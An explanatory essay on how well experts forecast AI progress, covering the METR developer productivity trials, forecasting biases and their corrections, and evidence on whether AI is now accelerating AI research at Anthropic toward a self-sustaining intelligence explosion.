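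The panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are much later. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050, which implies a chance of only about 40% by then. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027, so different groups of experts evidently hold very different views.

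The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to make its later dates earlier. This doesn't show how much earlier they should be, because benchmarks measure what is easy to score, while the AGI question covers every kind of office work.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about an acceleration they are experiencing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task.

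The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The table shows both trials. A minus sign means that AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI | 95% range |
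|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | – |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | – |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | – |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, late 2025, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) calls the newer data unreliable and thinks AI probably sped programmers up more than the data show. By then many programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, deliberately used assumptions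 that favoured large effects and found a speed-up of about 20%.

The slowdown in the first trial may thus be specific to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who knew their projects extremely well. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend partly on whether AI already accelerates AI research, and much of the evidence on this comes from asking the researchers. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said that the value of the work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. METR (2026) explains that people use AI for extra tasks that it makes quick. A researcher may build an interactive chart in an hour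 instead of ten, but if the project hardly needed the chart, the research is not ten times further along.

METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

When people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, they inflate estimates of the feedback loop and make an explosion look closer than it is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 15% needed for acceleration. Their estimate depends on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true gain was 2.7-fold, or 6% per point.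 If it was only twofold, as in the highest of METR's median estimates of value, it was 4% per point. These corrections are based on other people using other tools, so they show only how sensitive the estimate is to such errors.

Companies also publish counts that don't rely on memory. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 AI workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company adopted. These figures measure how much work machines do. If an AI workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's research effort would be 6.7 times what its staff alone could supply, but the count doesn't show what an AI workday is worth.

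### Why naming a bias does not settle the argument

Sceptics can attribute belief in an intelligence explosion to vivid stories and the planning fallacy, and believers can attribute doubt to exponential growth bias. Neither explanation bears on whether r is above 1. A person may believe something for a bad reason and still be right, so the arguments for the belief still need to be answered.

Explanations of this kind also need testing, even when they sound plausible. According to the popular Maes–Garreau law, AI experts predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this idea after comparing 55 predictions with the predictors' life expectancies, because only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

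Forecasts of AI progress err in both directions, sometimes within one group. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when AI will be able to do 18 particular tasks, such as winning at certain games. By 2023, researchers had moved their dates later for 15 of these tasks, but had moved the date when AI could do all tasks, not just these 18, 14 years earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a separate group's forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public concern about AI. Half of that group expected human-level AI by 2030, according to Epoch AI. These short timelines didn't lead the group to overestimate benchmarks, but one year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't confirm that human-level AI will arrive by 2030.

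The usual remedy for the planning fallacy, the outside view, works well where there are many similar cases. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in 2002 that rail projects had cost on average about 45% more than planned, so a planner can add that to the estimate for a new railway. Forecasters have no such record for intelligence explosions, and they disagree about which past events count as similar.

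Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a pattern based on few cases by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in ways the pattern ignores, and asking whether the pattern would still have held. Moore's law seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Hanson's series of growth transitions does worse, because it conflicts with many plausible views about how technology and society develop. For example, if the Industrial Revolution depended on an accident, its date can't be part of a regular series. The test shows what else supporters of such a pattern must believe, but it doesn't refute the pattern.

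### Corrections with measured benefits

Averaging several people's forecasts is the simplest correction. The gain follows from an identity:

(average forecast − truth)² = average of (forecast − truth)² − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one person expects AI in 20 years and another in 40, and it arrives in 35. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, or 125 on average, while the squared error of their average forecast is 25. If AI arrives in 60 years instead, averaging reduces the squared error only from 1,000 to 900, because both forecasts are wrong in the same direction. In 2001 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 30 comparisons and found that combining forecasts reduced errors by about 12.5% on average.

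Averaging forecasts does little to reduce errors that the forecasters share. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of people, yet its two question formats gave answers 17 years apart. A larger sample would have measured that gap more precisely but not removed it.

Track records help because forecasting skill lasts. In the tournaments that IARPA funded, about 70% of the people who ranked in the top 2% one year did so again the next. But most of those questions had answers within about a year, and nobody has shown that the same skill extends to events decades away. Superforecasters also underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, so a good record of forecasting politics is not enough. It would be better to give more weight to people who have predicted AI progress well, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify them.

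Breaking a question into parts has a more mixed record. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this on 280 people, who estimated quantities either directly or by multiplying simpler estimates. Multiplying simpler estimates improved accuracy when the quantity was very large and uncertain, but otherwise often made the answers worse. The computation needed for human-level AI is both large and uncertain. Breaking a forecast into parts also makes its errors easier to find and correct. Later researchers could see that Cotra's assumption about algorithms was wrong and replace it without discarding the rest of her forecast.

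Forecasts that multiply a chain of probabilities need more care. If an explosion requires ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the overall probability is 11%, but if each has a 90% chance, it is 35%. Slightly underestimating every step therefore makes an explosion look much less likely than it is. Forecasters also have to judge each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, which usually makes that step more likely. The method fails if it leaves out other routes to an explosion.

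These corrections work best on the measurable parts of an event without precedent. Forecasters can predict next year's r for software, or how much more a research team achieves with twice the computing power, and then check whether they were right. METR advises AI companies to measure the value of research instead of its speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people whose productivity is being estimated. It has not yet tested whether managers judge productivity more accurately.

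## How AI development since 2013 compares with what the evidence predicted

No AI system could do AI research when Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. By late 2026 AI systems do a good deal of it at the leading companies, so we can now check some of the predictions people drew from chips, evolution and economics against what happened.

### Neither a stall nor a breakthrough

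Yudkowsky expected a self-improving mind either to stall or to improve faster and faster, with few cases in between. For more than a year, AI development has fallen between those two outcomes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, though people still supplied the goals.

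In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and they are unverified. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

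The feedback model explains why a middle ground can exist. Suppose research effort is the sum of a fixed amount of human research and an amount of machine research that rises in proportion to A, the efficiency of AI software. If machines contribute a share m of the total, a 1% rise in A raises total effort by only m × 1%. With λ at 1, progress then accelerates without further help from people only if

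m × r > 1

For AI to keep research accelerating, machines must contribute more than 53% of research effort if r is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, and more than 83% if r is 1.2, the bottom. With a smaller share, AI still speeds up research but can't sustain the acceleration, and companies may take years to hand over enough of the work. If r is below 1, even full automation can't sustain it.

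Yudkowsky's prediction may still come true, because it concerns a system that improves itself without people, and nobody has built one. He paid little attention to the period before such a system exists, which may have been a mistake. Of his three scenarios, the closest to what has happened is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole world economy. So far AI's effect has been much more concentrated. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

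### How quickly AI crossed the human range

Yudkowsky also argued from the hominid record that engineers should cover the last stretch below human level quickly. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees in about the last 1% of the time since the first neurons evolved. One per cent of the 70 years since the Dartmouth conference is about eight months. He never claimed that the proportions would match, but a last stretch lasting many decades would be evidence against his argument.

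METR's time horizon is one way to measure how quickly AI systems are improving. METR estimates the length of software task that a system completes successfully half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. That is a 180-fold increase in two years, or one doubling every 3.2 months.

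An intelligence explosion requires the doubling time to shrink, but these three figures imply that it grew, from 2.7 months in the first year to four months in the second. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts Sonnet 3.7 at 60 minutes instead of 90, which makes the doubling times almost equal, at 3.1 and 3.3 months. Anthropic's estimates do show acceleration over a longer period, with the doubling time falling from seven months to roughly four.

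The horizon measure is reaching its limit just when it would be most useful. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the longest its tasks can measure. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80%, it was 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. No particular horizon counts as human level, because people can work on a project for years.

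On some tasks with a fixed goal, AI went from below human level to far above it within a year. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the original program was, so it is weak evidence of how much AI could speed up real training runs.

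Claude also did well on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored solutions by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

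Claude is less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked how they would continue. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. Five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 51%. This test favours the models because it uses moments when people had gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

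On Epoch AI's capability index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025. At about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, one would expect that gain from 12 times as much compute. A single score makes a trend easy to follow, but a model can gain points by getting better at what it already does well, and no score on the index corresponds to the level of a human researcher.

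This unevenness makes the comparison with evolution awkward. *Homo erectus* could find food, make tools, raise children and learn from others, all with one brain. AI never went through a stage like that. It has passed people at one task after another, sometimes slowly. In chess, a program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years later. Yudkowsky allowed that the last stage might be much harder if engineers matched human performance by other methods, so even a long delay before AI matches human research judgement wouldn't clearly refute him.

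The progress also took a rapidly growing effort. Training compute grew about 25-fold during the two years in which horizons grew 180-fold. As with the hominid skulls, rapid progress may be due as much to rising effort as to high returns on that effort.

### From more code to faster research

If sceptics are right about bottlenecks, a large gain in one part of the work should produce a much smaller gain in the final result. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern.

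| Measure at Anthropic | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code adopted per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8-fold | Company's count |
| Research staff's output with AI, March 2026 | About 4-fold | Median guess of 130 employees |
| Speed of research with AI, August 2026 | Less than 2-fold | Company's judgement |
| Pace of model improvement since October 2025 | 1.9-fold | METR's analysis of company data |

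Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. It says the true gain in output in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. The third figure comes from its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was twice as fast. A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research staff and fell below the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI.

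The gap between the first and third figures could simply reflect the time researchers spend on work other than coding. If writing code took 57% of their time and AI made that part eight times faster, the whole job would be only twice as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would be only 2.3 times as fast. According to a guess in a post from Redwood Research, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

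Checking is a bottleneck at Anthropic, which says its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%* describes an internal study in which reading everything Claude produced could take some teams more than half the working week. AI can also help with the checking. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so the bottleneck has eased but not gone away.

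Outside the AI companies, the amount of code has also grown much more than the amount of finished software. Anthropic notes that the code-hosting site GitHub received about a billion code changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a 14-fold rise in the yearly rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Releases are an imperfect measure of value, and ordinary software differs from AI research, but the gap between activity and output is large.

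Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that this kind of friction will make progress look closer to a straight line than an exponential, because adding more agents and computing to a problem produces more waste and repetition. This is hard to test because the shape of the trend depends on the measure. A steady gain in points on Epoch's index is a straight line, while the same models' time horizons double every few months, which is exponential.

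The best outside evidence on the pace of AI development is a METR review published on November 5, 2026. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff between August 12 and October 29. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

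METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and did not think faster growth in computing power explained it. On that estimate, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant, though METR saw signs that Claude's independent contributions might soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, some employees put their own speed-up as high as 12-fold.

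Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

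Even so, the result is larger than forecasters expected. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If Anthropic's index rises in step with the logarithm of effective computation, as Epoch's does, the growth rate of effective computation at one company had nearly doubled by October 2026.

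### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A faster pace doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic kept adding staff and computers while AI took on more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could keep accelerating without those additions only if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet that threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

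Their estimate of 9% per point, based on the fourfold gain that staff reported, is below the threshold. But it is an average over all 16 points since February 2025, and the gains probably came late, since METR's first developer trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, with the same timing, each recent point would have added 9%, which is below it.

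Cunningham and colleagues agree that the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might not last, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

METR's review of Anthropic allows another rough test. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms account for about 41% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If compute kept contributing at the same rate while AI raised the total pace 1.7-fold, all the extra progress must have come from algorithms improving 2.8 times as fast as before. In the simple model, machines would then contribute 64% of research effort. The same steps applied to METR's 95% range give a share of 50% to 78%.

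The threshold was between 53% and 83%, so Anthropic could be on either side of it. In August the company judged that its research was less than twice as fast, which implies a machine share below 50%. That is below the threshold for any r up to 1.9. The two results may differ because METR's index overstates progress, or because research sped up between August and October. Both calculations also assume that machine researchers can freely replace human ones and never wait for computing power to run experiments. If they do have to wait, the threshold is higher.

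AI might also accelerate only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the compute needed for training is the sum of what two algorithms use, and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount at first, making one algorithm ten times more efficient makes training 1.8 times more efficient, and no further improvement to that algorithm can raise the total gain above twofold. They think AI may similarly improve quickly in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and more slowly elsewhere. A company could then see a self-sustaining acceleration on its benchmarks without a similar one in the wider economy.

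Money could ease some of these limits. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite AI company revenue growth of around threefold a year. This loop is slower because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded much surer that the process had begun. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 12, 2026, that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei used the essay to call for regulation and a broader slowdown.

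Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. As the note for METR explains, some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development, and in that sense Amodei is plainly right. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, which Cunningham and colleagues' estimate does not support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Amodei's opinion deserves some weight because he can see the evidence that his company removed from METR's review. But METR saw that evidence too and, according to McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat, concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.
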